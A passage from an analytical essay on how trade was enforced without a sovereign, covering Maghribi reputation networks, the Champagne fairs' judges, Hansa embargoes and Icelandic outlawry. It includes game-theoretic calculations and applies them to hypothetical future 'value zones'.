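These counts are limited evidence because people left papers in the Geniza haphazardly. Edwards and Ogilvie later objected that the surviving documents cannot show how often traders relied on the law. A court may also hear few cases because everyone fears it. Boycotts may be rare for the same reason, so the scarcity of recorded boycotts does not refute Greif either.

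Individual letters are more informative. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie read the case as beginning in a court of law. Greif (2012) replied in *The Maghribi traders* that they had relied on a translation, and that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network, which suggests that the damage to his reputation outlasted the charge.

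In another case, Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān in Fustat accused his agent Yaḥyā in Tunisia of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After appealing to the court several times without result, Ya‘qūb threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west", and especially in Jerusalem, about Yaḥyā's conduct. Yaḥyā wrote that people had turned hostile and that his debtors were withholding what they owed. But a community leader comforted him by recalling that Ya‘qūb had made such accusations before. Ya‘qūb's own poor reputation made his charge less credible.

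Greif takes this case to show that reputation was powerful and the court weak, since the court never made Yaḥyā pay. But Ya‘qūb used the court to press his claim, and Yaḥyā hoped it would clear him. Greif also says that courts made cheating public, helped to define it, and settled disputes over debts and accounts that would otherwise have called for a costly boycott. Enforcement by reputation and enforcement by courts were probably more closely connected than either side's summary suggests.

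His model also predicts that members will seldom hire outsiders, who have less to lose within the group. In his sample, 2% of the agents were Muslim. By his count, his critics' counterexamples involved six to ten people, out of at least 550 partners and agents. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, by contrast, people from elsewhere sent or carried at least 18.3% of the value that went abroad through agents. Language, religion and family ties could explain part of this large difference.

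Later scholars have moved away from the idea of a closed coalition. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, accepted that the business community used group reputation to enforce agreements, but in a rather different way than Greif described. In *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean*, Goldberg (2012) described merchants who used both gossip and the law. She found no evidence that the community ever expelled a full merchant or had the power to do so, and elsewhere called reputation "a very minor plank" on top of a framework of markets and legal institutions.

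Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) argues that reputation could have supported the trade without a coalition. Drawing on about 200 letters in English translation, Bernstein finds that traders in each port knew one another well and that a smaller number of ties linked the ports. News could gather in each port and reach the others in a few steps, so no trader had to keep everyone informed. The analysis shows that the network could have worked this way, but doesn't establish that it did. Bernstein also doubts the wage premium, because most Maghribis exchanged services of roughly equal value instead of paying their agents a wage. A trader who overpaid would have been owed more in return.

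The evidence supports a narrower account than the original one. News about conduct circulated, and traders whom an alleged cheat had not harmed sometimes withdrew from him, which is multilateral punishment. Even Edwards and Ogilvie concede, in the published version of their article, that some traders formed a web of trusted associates which helped to enforce contracts. There is only weak evidence for a body that could exclude members, or for the wage premium that, in Greif's account, gave merchants a reason to join in the punishment. The Maghribis also lived under governments that could compel them. They are therefore a good example of reputation reducing the work that courts had to do, but not of reputation replacing courts.

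### When nobody passes on the news

Multilateral punishment can work in principle even if nobody gossips. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies groups whose members meet in random pairs and know only what has happened to themselves. Each member cooperates until someone cheats them and then defects against everyone. Defection spreads from the victim to the victim's next partners, and from them to others, until the people the cheat meets defect too. If members are patient enough, this prospect can deter them from cheating in the first place.

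A group of four is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the four pair off at random in each round, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and A cheats B and defects from then on. In the next round there is a one-in-three chance that A meets B again, and then defection doesn't spread. Otherwise A and B each meet one of the other two, and by the end of the round everybody is defecting. Comparing A's total payoff from cheating with the payoff from steady cooperation gives a threshold of about 0.69.

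| How the other three respond | Discount factor needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|
| All learn of it at once and defect against the cheat | 0.50 |
| Nobody passes on news, but defection spreads by contagion | 0.69 |
| Only the victim punishes | 0.75 |

Victims must also be willing to spread the infection. B could try to slow it down by cooperating with the next partner, so that there is still someone to cheat later. In this group, B would lose 2 immediately for, at best, a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 in the next round, so B passes the infection on. In larger groups the temptation to slow it down can be greater, and Kandori's result required the loss from being cheated to be large enough to outweigh that temptation. Glenn Ellison removed this requirement in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). He also showed how the whole group could use a random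 signal that everyone can see to determine when to stop punishing.

Without such a signal, contagion is very risky when much is at stake. One mistake in the group of four would probably end all cooperation within two or three rounds, and most of the losses would fall on parties who had done nothing wrong. Value zones would therefore have good reason to prefer a system that identifies the cheat.

In a larger group, any two parties meet less often, so they gain more from sharing reputations. When *N* parties are paired at random, bilateral punishment needs a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.75 for four parties and 0.999 for a thousand. If everyone learns of a breach at once, the threshold stays at 0.5 whatever the group's size. But a larger group is also harder to inform. The number of infected members can at most double each round, so contagion needs at least ten rounds to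 reach a thousand. Gossip can be faster, but Edwards and Ogilvie cite the economist Avinash Dixit's point that it must be accurate as well as quick.

Members also need to agree on what counts as cheating. Leeson's *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* (2008) argues that multilateral punishment is liable to break down in large, socially diverse populations, and proposes that strangers can still trade if they first send costly signals of good faith. The Maghribis shared a religion, a region of origin and business customs. Groups that divided the universe because their values would not converge may have much less in common, so a zone that follows its own reading of an agreement could look like a cheat to some of its neighbours but not others.

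### When bad luck looks like cheating

Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2019), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, ran an experiment to test how doubt about the facts affects shared reputation. Laboratory subjects played merchants and agents, though the instructions gave these roles neutral names.

Their 2017 working paper describes 24 sessions with 576 participants in all. In each session, 12 merchants and 12 agents played 12 rounds. No pair met twice, so bilateral punishment was impossible.

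In each round a merchant could stay out, which gave each player 10, or entrust goods to the agent. The agent could then share the proceeds, giving each of them 20, or keep all 40. Even if the agent shared, chance sometimes destroyed the merchant's part, and the merchant could not tell this from cheating. A merchant who received nothing could give the agent a permanent bad reputation, which every later partner would see. The experimenters varied the risk of bad luck and whether reporting an agent was free or cost 5. The table gives the results when reporting cost 5, which is closer to the position of a merchant who had to write letters.

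| Risk of bad luck | Merchants who traded | Agents who shared | Merchant's average earnings | Agent's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 81% | 13.65 | 18.84 |
| 5% | 68% | 72% | 12.45 | 20.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 52% | 9.40 | 19.84 |
| 30% | 44% | 56% | 8.72 | 18.28 |

With free reports and no bad luck, 78% of merchants traded and 89% of agents shared. When the risk of bad luck was 30%, these figures fell to 41% and 59%.

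Hajikhameneh and Rubin stress that when reports were costly, a 5% risk of chance losses left total earnings about the same. Merchants gave agents with bad reputations the benefit of the doubt, and the extra trade offset the losses, but the gains from that trade went to the agents. Agents with bad reputations were no more likely to share than they had been without the risk, and they were less likely to share when reports were costly.

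The results at higher risks are more worrying for zones. At 30%, a merchant facing only honest agents would have earned 14 on average by trading, but merchants averaged 8.72, less than the 10 they could have had by always staying out. Even with a shared record of reputations, moderate doubt was enough to make merchants worse off on average if they trusted others. The experiment had no condition without such a record, so we can't tell from it how much reputation increased cooperation.

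The permanent mark may have made matters worse. Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite a model by Ali and Miller (2016) in which permanent ostracism discourages victims from reporting cheats. A victim who reports a cheat has fewer people worth cooperating with, and so less reason to stay honest with the rest. Forgiveness after a time, or after compensation as among the Maghribis, partly avoids this problem.

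### Rare pairs and rare contact

Suppose a zone has 20 partners and meets them in turn, with a discount factor of 0.95 from one meeting to the next. It meets any given partner once every 20 meetings, so the discount factor within a pair is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 0.36. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so bilateral punishment fails. A zone that cheats one partner gains 2 now and loses 2 at every later meeting with that partner, a loss worth only about 1.1 today. If all 20 partners stop cooperating, the zone loses 2 at every later meeting with anyone, a loss worth 38 today.

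Even slow news of cheating can deter it. A zone that decides to cheat can exploit every partner it meets until new partners have been warned, but cheating isn't worthwhile if it can exploit no more than 13 partners before then.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, these figures roughly describe a zone that meets each of 20 neighbours once a century. It meets one of them every five years, which is often enough for multilateral punishment to work. If there are only four zones, and each has one meeting a century in total, the discount factor from one meeting to the next is about 0.37, and multilateral punishment fails even if everyone learns of every breach at once. Bilateral punishment does far worse, because a zone that meets its three partners in turn meets each of them only once in 300 years, which gives a discount factor within each pair of about 0.05.

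Shared reputation joins a zone's dealings with many partners into something like one long relationship. It therefore makes up for rare meetings between particular pairs, but not for rare meetings overall. The 69-year limit at a discount rate of 1% still holds, but it now applies to the gap between a zone's meetings with any partner.

Zones also have less reason to join a boycott when there are few of them. Greif's merchants can refuse to hire a cheat because honest agents are waiting for work, and Harbord notes that the strategy stops being viable once there are fewer honest agents than merchants. In the example with wages, a merchant with no honest alternative would hire the cheat, since he would gain 5 from the cheat's work and pay him 2.80. A zone with three possible partners, each offering something the others lack, would often be in that merchant's position, especially if the cheat were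 the strongest of the four zones.

A nearby bystander could punish a breach much sooner than a distant victim could. If Andy cheats Earl, the news takes 2.5 million years to reach Earl, but a third zone 20 light years from Andy could learn of it in 20 years and stop cooperating with him. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that is soon enough to deter Andy, provided he gains as much from this neighbour's cooperation as he does by cheating Earl. The neighbour would have to see the breach for itself, since a complaint from Earl would arrive millions of years too late. It would also need to know what Andy had promised and have some reason to care whether he kept his promise.

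## Judges and records: how parties learn who has cheated

News of a breach does little for bystanders unless somebody checks it, remembers it and passes it to the next person who needs it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argued that a judge could do this without the power to make anyone obey. Its model drew on the law merchant, a body of commercial law that medieval merchants supposedly made and applied themselves, and on the trade fairs of Champagne, now in north-eastern France. Historians have since rejected much of that history, but the model's logic doesn't depend on it.

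### A judge with no power to coerce

Milgrom and colleagues start from conditions in which ordinary reputation cannot deter cheating. The supply of traders is endless, no two meet twice, and each knows only what happened in its own dealings. Nothing a trader does can affect how its later partners behave, even through a chain of other people, so Kandori's contagion can't deter cheating either. As a result, every trader cheats in every trade in every equilibrium.

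Adding a judge changes this. Each round then has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
3. A trader who paid for the query in step 1 may pay again to accuse the partner of cheating.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. The loser chooses whether to pay.
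6. The judge records any refusal.

This example uses the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where 1 is now the payoff from a refusal to trade. A query costs 0.5, a complaint costs 1, damages are 4 and the discount factor is 0.9. The steps are easiest to check in reverse order.

A trader who loses a case and pays the damages gives up 4. If he refuses, his refusal is recorded and he never trades again, so he gets 1 in each later round instead of 2.5 (3 from honest trade, less the 0.5 query fee). Losing 1.5 in every later round is equivalent to losing 13.5 today, so he pays. The victim expects this and spends 1 on a complaint to receive 4. A trader can therefore expect only 1 from cheating (5 less the 4 in damages), so he stays honest and gets 3.

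The query is worth making because only a trader who has made one can complain. A partner could cheat a trader who skips the query and face no penalty, so trade between them breaks down, and the trader who skipped it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5.

Traders also have a selfish reason to shun anyone with an unpaid judgment. Someone who is already shunned has less to lose by cheating again, so he will cheat and ignore any new award. Greif's account of the Maghribi coalition gives a similar reason, but there it depends on a wage premium.

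More generally, let *q* be the cost of a query, *c* the cost of a complaint, *J* the sum the victim receives, and *F* what paying it costs the loser. *F* may be larger than *J* because some value can be lost in the transfer. With these payoffs, the system works if

*J* ≥ *c* and 2 ≤ *F* ≤ (2 − *q*)*d*/(1 − *d*).

Damages must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make a complaint worthwhile, but smaller than the value of staying in business. If a query costs 0.5 and a complaint costs little, damages can meet these conditions only when the discount factor is at least 0.57. The threshold would be 0.5 if everyone learned of every breach for free.

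The system can work even when its costs are high. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. The system still works with a discount factor of 0.9. The threat of complaints and damages deters cheating without anyone having to carry it out, so traders bear only the cost of the query.

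The judge also needs to report very little. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses that traders need adequate information rather than complete histories, and that a cheat who pays what he owes returns to good standing, much as a Maghribi agent could by compensating his victim.

Milgrom and colleagues warn that fines in their model may fail if traders live far apart and hold their wealth in forms that are hard to transfer, such as land. This limit is awkward for zones, whose wealth might be mostly stars. A zone would probably have to compensate a victim by giving up a claim or performing a service, and the victim would then need to know that it had done so.

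### What keeps the judge honest

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge is honest. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the trader can't warn anyone.

The judge's problem is that nobody can trust him to stop at one bribe. In the equilibrium they describe, a trader who pays once expects similar demands in every later round, large enough to absorb all the profit from trading. With no future profits to protect, the trader's best course after paying is to cheat the current partner and ignore the damages. Paying even a tiny bribe thus brings about 4.5 now (5 less the query) and 1 in each later round. Refusing brings 1 now, because there is no trade this time, and 2.5 in each later round. Refusing is always at least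 as good if

4 − *q* ≤ (2 − *q*)*d*/(1 − *d*).

When the query costs 0.5, the discount factor must be at least 0.7. Above that level, traders refuse to pay bribes, so a judge who demands one gets nothing and loses a fee. He stays honest mainly because the traders are patient. Even if he cared only about today, he would gain nothing by asking.

This condition is harder to meet when dealings are rarer or the temptation in a single case is greater. The table gives the longest gap between a trader's dealings at which the condition still holds, with a discount rate of 1% a year and the query cost and gains from honest trade held fixed.

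| Gain from cheating once | Longest gap at which damages deter cheating | Longest gap at which traders refuse any bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 years | 36 years |
| 10 | 14 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

The limits would not tighten if honest trade became more valuable in the same proportion. The danger arises when zones that usually do little business with each other face an exceptional case, such as a disputed star system. The prospect of losing a modest trade that recurs once a generation will not deter a party that stands to gain 100 by cheating.

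A guilty party might also bribe the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues call this probably the most difficult kind of corruption to deter, and they don't solve it. In a rough calculation, the judge has less reason to refuse when there are fewer parties. Someone who can hide a judgment, cheat again and ignore the new award gains up to 3.5, and could offer the judge most of that. Suppose the judge keeps every query fee and would lose his post if he took the bribe. At a discount factor of 0.6, his future fees are worth 750 with 1,000 traders but only 3 with four zones. The four zones might still catch him more easily, because a victim who never received the damages could tell the other two zones directly.

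### Who judged at Champagne

The Champagne fairs were held six times a year in four towns, and each lasted about six weeks. For much of the thirteenth century they were the main market where Flemish and French merchants exchanged cloth for Italian spices and luxuries. Milgrom and colleagues noted that the fairs controlled entry, so a merchant could presume that anyone he met there had no unpaid judgments.

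Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who heard merchants' disputes and by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use town and church courts, and could appeal. In 1296 the city of Milan appealed to the Parlement de Paris, a royal court, against a ban the wardens had imposed. The counts also protected travellers. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault II wrote to the regent of France demanding compensation.

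Milgrom and colleagues allowed that a judge might be a local official, so what the wardens could do matters more than who appointed them. The wardens could imprison a debtor, which the judge in the model cannot do.

Scholars have also challenged the idea of a law merchant. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, argued that merchants' customs operated within a framework of public police power and might have failed without it. She went further in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), writing that the law merchant of the private-ordering literature never existed, although some of the elements scholars built it from were real. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law among merchants. The phrase appears in medieval England but not on the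 Continent, and it referred almost entirely to special court procedures. The theory still has defenders. *One More Time With Feeling*, a Mercatus Center paper, disputes the claim that private arbitration always relies on background support from the state.

Edwards and Ogilvie also explain why the counts were fairly neutral judges. The fair towns had no powerful merchants of their own who could lobby for privileges, and the counts earned a large income from keeping every group of visitors satisfied. That changed after 1285, when Champagne came under the French crown. King Philip IV was often short of money and later at war with Flanders. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The authorities then banned Flemish merchants for failing to pay debts they could not pay because the crown had taken their property. Tax revenue from five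 of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 around 1310.

Italian merchants had a similar experience. In 1291 the crown arrested them, released them in return for large payments, and then demanded more in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311. This closely resembles the repeated extortion that traders in the model expect after paying a bribe. Fees keep a judge neutral only while he can't gain more by taking sides.

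Sgard (2015), in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*, likewise finds that merchants had to bargain with the fairs' rulers for guarantees against extortion. Sgard traces the fairs' reach to agreements and power struggles with authorities across Europe. In this account, threats of reprisal were effective because the French king had political leverage and merchants wanted access to the market.

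### What is left of the model

The historical findings don't affect the model's algebra. If its conditions hold, each step is still worthwhile for the person taking it. But the findings remove the model's best example, and with it the main evidence that a judge who cannot use force can support trade on a large scale.

Part of the mechanism survives in the critics' account. The counts' courts could seize a debtor only while he was in Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants who had gone home usually paid anyway, because they could escape the courts only by never returning to the most profitable market in Europe. The loser in the model makes the same comparison. From about 1260 the wardens could also write to a debtor's local authorities and, after at least three letters, threaten to ban all merchants under that jurisdiction from the fairs if it failed to collect. But London stalled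 the wardens for seven years in one case, and Florence once replied that it was too busy. The fairs had flourished for some eighty years before anyone used such bans to enforce commercial contracts.

Kadens has studied credit networks that bound whole societies together in debt. According to barnoldlaw's *Credit Referencing* (2015), she questions in her article whether the wish to keep a good name makes people keep their promises. If it often doesn't, accurate records will deter less cheating than the model predicts.

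Courts can also undermine the boycotts they are supposed to strengthen. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models traders placed around a circle, where distance stands for differences in location, knowledge or culture. Traders further apart meet less often and hear less about each other's past. A court can use force, so it may impose larger penalties than a community's boycott, but its officials are less able than the community to tell whether somebody cheated.

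Masten and Prüfer find that communities and courts support different kinds of trade, and that a community's sanctions extend what a court can achieve. Courts, however, weaken community sanctions, because people who would have refused to deal with a known cheat will risk it once a court offers some protection. They suggest that cheaper and safer transport changed what medieval merchants traded over long distances, which first favoured community enforcement and later state courts. Growing state power is therefore only one possible reason why courts replaced community enforcement.

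Zones could face the same problem if they gave a judge limited powers, such as control over some deposited resources. A zone that could recover part of its losses from the deposit would have less reason to shun a cheat. A judge with weak powers could therefore deter cheating less than a judge with none, unless the deposits were large enough to replace the boycott.

### A judge for four or five zones

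Milgrom and colleagues designed their judge for a community too large for members to know one another's records. But four or five zones can each remember what the others have done, and they could also keep copies of a shared ledger. Almendares notes that blockchains and similar technologies can store entire transaction histories, which is more than the system needs, but a central judge is useful when parties dispute what counts as cheating. Zones would need a judge mainly to establish facts and interpret promises.

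An impartial judge would be hard to find. The counts of Champagne had no merchants of their own to favour and earned fees from all sides, but a zone judging its neighbours would probably trade with both and might share the values of one. In a dispute between two of five zones, the other three could vote, though two allies among them could decide the outcome by voting together. The zones might instead build an artificial judge together and inspect it before they separated. This would require less trust than building an artificial sovereign, because a corrupt judge could ruin a zone's reputation but could not conquer it.

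Even an honest judge needs evidence, but the model assumes that a complaint reveals the truth. The evidence available between distant zones would depend on what they had promised.

| Promise | What a distant observer might see |
|---|---|
| Leave a star system empty | Structures that block the star's light or give off heat |
| Use no more than a set amount of energy | Total waste heat, unless the zone hides it or directs it elsewhere |
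| Run copies of Earl | A working computer, but not what it computes |
| Create no suffering | Almost nothing that bears on the promise |

Forethought's example of Earl and Andy falls in the third row. A judge near Andy would get news sooner than Earl would, but would still see only the outside of the computer.

Cryptography might help with some promises of this kind. A machine can already produce a mathematical proof that it ran a particular program on particular inputs, although making the proof usually takes far more computing than running the program. Andy could perhaps prove that he had run a certain amount of Earl. But the proof wouldn't cover his other machines, so it couldn't show that a zone contains no suffering. To check that, outsiders would need access to the inside of the zone. Without that access, zones that want enforceable bargains would do better to trade things that others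 can see or count, such as territory and energy.

Uncertain evidence can also make false accusations profitable. In the earlier example, a complaint costs 1 and damages are 4, so accusing an honest partner is profitable if the judge wrongly upholds more than a quarter of such complaints. A higher complaint fee can deter liars without deterring victims, but only if true complaints succeed more often than false ones. If the judge upholds 60% of true complaints and 30% of false ones, a true complaint brings 2.4 on average and a false one 1.2, so the fee should be set between those two sums. A cheat would still expect to pay 2.4 in damages, which is more than the 2 gained by cheating. If the judge cannot distinguish Andy's cheating from his honesty at all, the two success rates are equal and no fee can deter liars without also deterring victims.

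Honest judges can also disagree. In 1299–1300 the Champagne wardens asked the lord mayor of London to arrest a Florentine merchant who they said owed 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the merchant's account and concluded that he owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants from the fairs. Zones with different values could easily deadlock in the same way over what an agreement meant. A zone that believed it had kept its word might refuse on principle to pay damages, even if exclusion would hurt it more. If there were only four zones and the other three enforced the verdict, each of the three would lose one of its three possible partners.

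## Boycotts against a stronger party: merchant guilds and exclusion

Boycotters lose the most when the offender is their strongest partner. Medieval merchants met this problem whenever they traded abroad, because the ruler of a foreign port had soldiers and they did not. He could seize their goods, or stand by while his subjects did. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif describes how, in about 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and the English merchants beat the Flemings and took their silver and goods. Foreigners could rarely respond with force, since castles favoured the defender and distant ports were risky to attack, but they could stay away. Staying away is a form of exclusion, which means punishing someone without force by withholding trade or other benefits of cooperation.

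### Why losing one merchant costs a ruler nothing

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds arose so that rulers could make believable promises of safety. A ruler needs such a promise as much as the merchants do, because merchants who expect to be robbed stay away. In their model, the threat of losing one merchant's business cannot make the promise believable once trade is large, however patient the ruler is.

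Let *f*(*m*) be the total value of trade in a period when *m* merchants visit. It rises with *m* up to *M*, the efficient number of merchants, and falls beyond that. The ruler collects a tax of τ on each unit of value and spends *c* on protecting it, so he keeps (τ − *c*)*f*(*m*). If he leaves a fraction ε of the merchants unprotected, he saves ε*cf*(*m*). The model treats outright robbery in the same way. Suppose the cheated merchants never come back and nobody else reacts. Starting from *M*, the ruler's payoff from cheating once is then

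*f*(*M*)[τ − *c*(1 − ε)] + γ(τ − *c*)*f*((1 − ε)*M*),

where γ = *d*/(1 − *d*) is the value today of receiving 1 in every later period. Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives what he gains, per unit of ε, by cheating a very small fraction:

*cf*(*M*) − γ(τ − *c*)*Mf*′(*M*).

The first term is what the ruler saves now by cheating a merchant, and the second is the tax he loses later. But trade peaks when *M* merchants come, so *f*′(*M*) is zero and the second term vanishes. Losing one merchant doesn't change total trade, so the ruler can cheat him without losing any later tax.

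Gossip doesn't help either, because if *K* merchants stay away for every one the ruler cheats, the second term is multiplied by *K* but is still zero.

A guild changes this by calling everyone away at once. The ruler then compares what he saves with the average merchant's future taxes instead of the last merchant's. If the chance that the guild discovers the abuse is at least as large as the fraction of merchants he cheats, he stays honest when

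*c* ≤ γ(τ − *c*).

For example, let *f*(*m*) = 2*m* − *m*²/1,000. The efficient number of merchants is then 1,000, and at that number the average merchant's trade is worth 1 per period. The tax is 10%, protection costs 5%, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cheating one merchant saves the ruler 0.05.

| Who stays away afterwards | Ruler's later loss, valued today |
|---|---|
| The victim | 0.00045 |
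| The victim and nine friends | 0.045 |
| All 1,000 merchants, with a 1-in-1,000 chance that the guild finds out | 0.45 |

Only the guild deters him. But the example departs slightly from the theorem, because eleven merchants staying away would be enough to deter him. The theorem assumes that each merchant is vanishingly small, and value zones may not be. Greif similarly argues that each large Italian city in the medieval period mattered so much to the ports where its merchants traded that it could act alone, while most German towns were too small and had to combine. Four or five zones would be more like the Italian cities, because each would be a large part of every other zone's trade.

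### Merchants who break the embargo

An embargo raises the value of anyone who ignores it. With few merchants left, the ruler can't afford to lose another, so even a merchant without a guild behind him can trust the ruler's promise. The ruler treats *m* merchants honestly on these terms as long as

*cf*(*m*) ≤ γ(τ − *c*)*mf*′(*m*),

with the same condition holding for every smaller number. In the example this allows 941 merchants to go on trading safely during the embargo. Total trade then falls only from 1,000 to about 996.5, and the ruler's loss, valued today, falls from 450 to about 1.6. An embargo this leaky deters almost nothing.

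Greif and colleagues therefore conclude that a guild may also need power over its own members. Guilds often had a monopoly on some trade at home, and a member who broke an embargo risked losing his share of it. Under a Flemish rule of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild's decisions could not sell, lodge or eat with the others. Genoa also held its merchants to its embargoes. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Three years later a Genoese merchant fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz, and his father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise.

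That embargo led the ruler to promise compensation and good treatment in 1344, but it didn't ensure that the promise would be kept. When the Genoese returned, people in Tabriz robbed many of them and killed others.

*On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) offers a different explanation of why merchants observed embargoes. Guilds usually ended an embargo once the ruler had compensated the victims. The ruler could therefore rob the embargo breakers, whom no guild would protect, then pay the compensation and reopen trade with everyone. In the paper's example, robbing 941 embargo breakers saves him about 50, while compensating one victim costs about 0.05. Merchants who foresee this stay away without any threat from their guild. The demand for compensation therefore makes breaking the embargo dangerous, although most of these merchants receive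 none themselves.

### The Hansa's embargoes

The best-documented embargoes are those of the Hansa, a league of mostly German trading towns. The table draws on Greif's chapter and on von der Fehr and Harbord.

| Dates | Target | Who took part or broke ranks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280–82 | Bruges | Most other foreign merchants joined | New agreement, which Bruges soon ignored for the Germans |
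| 1284 | Norway | Bremen refused | Famine, after which Norway made amends |
| 1307–09 | Bruges | The Germans acted alone | Bruges kept the agreement, and trade flourished for about 50 years |
| 1358–60 | Bruges and Flanders | Cologne held firm; Kampen, a non-member, traded | Compensation and detailed new privileges |
| 1388–92 | Flanders | The Prussian towns refused | Compensation, but the Hansa dropped many demands |
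| 1435–36 | England | Cologne and others traded | The Hansa moderated its claims |
| 1451 | Flanders | Cologne and the Prussian towns traded | The Hansa narrowed the embargo |

Greif sees a turning point in 1284, when the other Hanseatic towns expelled Bremen for refusing to join an embargo. He argues that the Hansa could now discipline its members, and that this is why its embargo of 1307 had a lasting effect when the one of 1280 did not. Von der Fehr and Harbord respond that Bremen traded successfully outside the league for 74 years before asking to return. They find no other case in which the Hansa expelled a town for refusing to join an embargo, and note that in 1388 it deliberately left the Prussian towns unpunished.

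The history also raises a problem for their own theory, which implies that a city under embargo will cheat those who break it. Flanders gave the Prussian towns special concessions in 1388, and they traded there throughout the embargo. Towns seem to have joined embargoes when it suited them, and the embargoes worked when enough towns joined. An embargo could bring in money even when some towns broke it, as when Bruges paid 11,100 Flemish pounds in 1392.

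Geography also mattered. Norway depended on imported grain, and the German towns posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, which is closer to a blockade than a boycott. The Maghribi traders boycotted Sicily around 1050 without a formal guild or ships to enforce it. When Sicily's ruler charged them a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified, they sent their goods to Tunisia, and he gave way after a year.

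### Guilds as cartels

Sheilagh Ogilvie, who co-wrote the critiques of the Maghribi and Champagne stories, rejects this whole account of guilds. In *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), which von der Fehr and Harbord quote at length, she argues that guilds lasted because they helped influential groups take resources from the rest of society, and that their embargoes were meant to win privileges such as safety and lower taxes for their members, never to make trade safer for everyone.

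Greif replies that if guilds were only cartels, powerful rulers had no obvious reason to help foreign merchants form them. Cartels should also reduce trade, but trade often grew after merchants obtained security agreements. Genoa's trade with North Africa had never exceeded 500 lire a year before an agreement of 1161, and then rose to 1,057 lire, although the agreement cut customs duties only slightly.

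Neither point settles the matter. Von der Fehr and Harbord mention a model by Roberta Dessi and Ogilvie in which a guild pays a ruler for exclusive privileges, so that both gain at other people's expense. This would explain why rulers cooperated. The Genoese figures are also weak evidence for boycotts because, as Greif notes, Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies. A guild could easily have both protected its members from a ruler and shut out their competitors. Greif himself writes that the Hansa, once secure, crushed rival groups of traders.

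### Exclusion as law

Guilds used exclusion against rulers, and whole legal systems have relied on it too. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that law doesn't need police, because a community can deny lawbreakers the benefits of membership. Their main early example is Iceland from about 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64. It had courts and a national assembly but no king, police or public prosecutors.

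An Icelander who had suffered a wrong had to bring the case himself. For a petty offence the court imposed a fine of three marks. A man who didn't pay became a lesser outlaw and was banished for three years. If he didn't leave, he became a full outlaw. He then lost all his rights for life, and anyone could kill him without penalty. Offenders therefore had a reason to accept each penalty, since refusing it brought a harsher one. Helping an outlaw was also an offence, which gave bystanders a reason to shun him too.

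Exclusion was a severe punishment in Iceland because few people could survive the winter without their neighbours. But the last step in enforcement was violence. *Discipline or Punish?* (2020), a chapter on Norse outlawry, describes making a man liable to be killed as part of the penalty's main function. Iceland therefore shows that a society can enforce law without a sovereign, but not that it can do so by exclusion alone.

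Modern treaties come closer to pure exclusion. The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of substances that damage the ozone layer. The ozone layer protects everyone, so no country can punish a violator by withholding it. The treaty therefore restricts trade in certain substances to members, which gives them a benefit they can withhold. Members can suspend a violator's trading rights, and all members must then respect the suspension. Zones could borrow this design for rules that have no natural penalty. For instance, they might share research only with zones that ban torture, though they would still have to detect the torture.

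Hathaway and Shapiro also point out that a country that has already cut itself off, as Burma largely had when they wrote, has little left to lose from exclusion. They add that exclusion without force works only when the benefit depends on what the others do. Zones can stop sending discoveries to an offender, but withdrawing their permission won't stop it from using a star it already holds.

### Antigua against the United States

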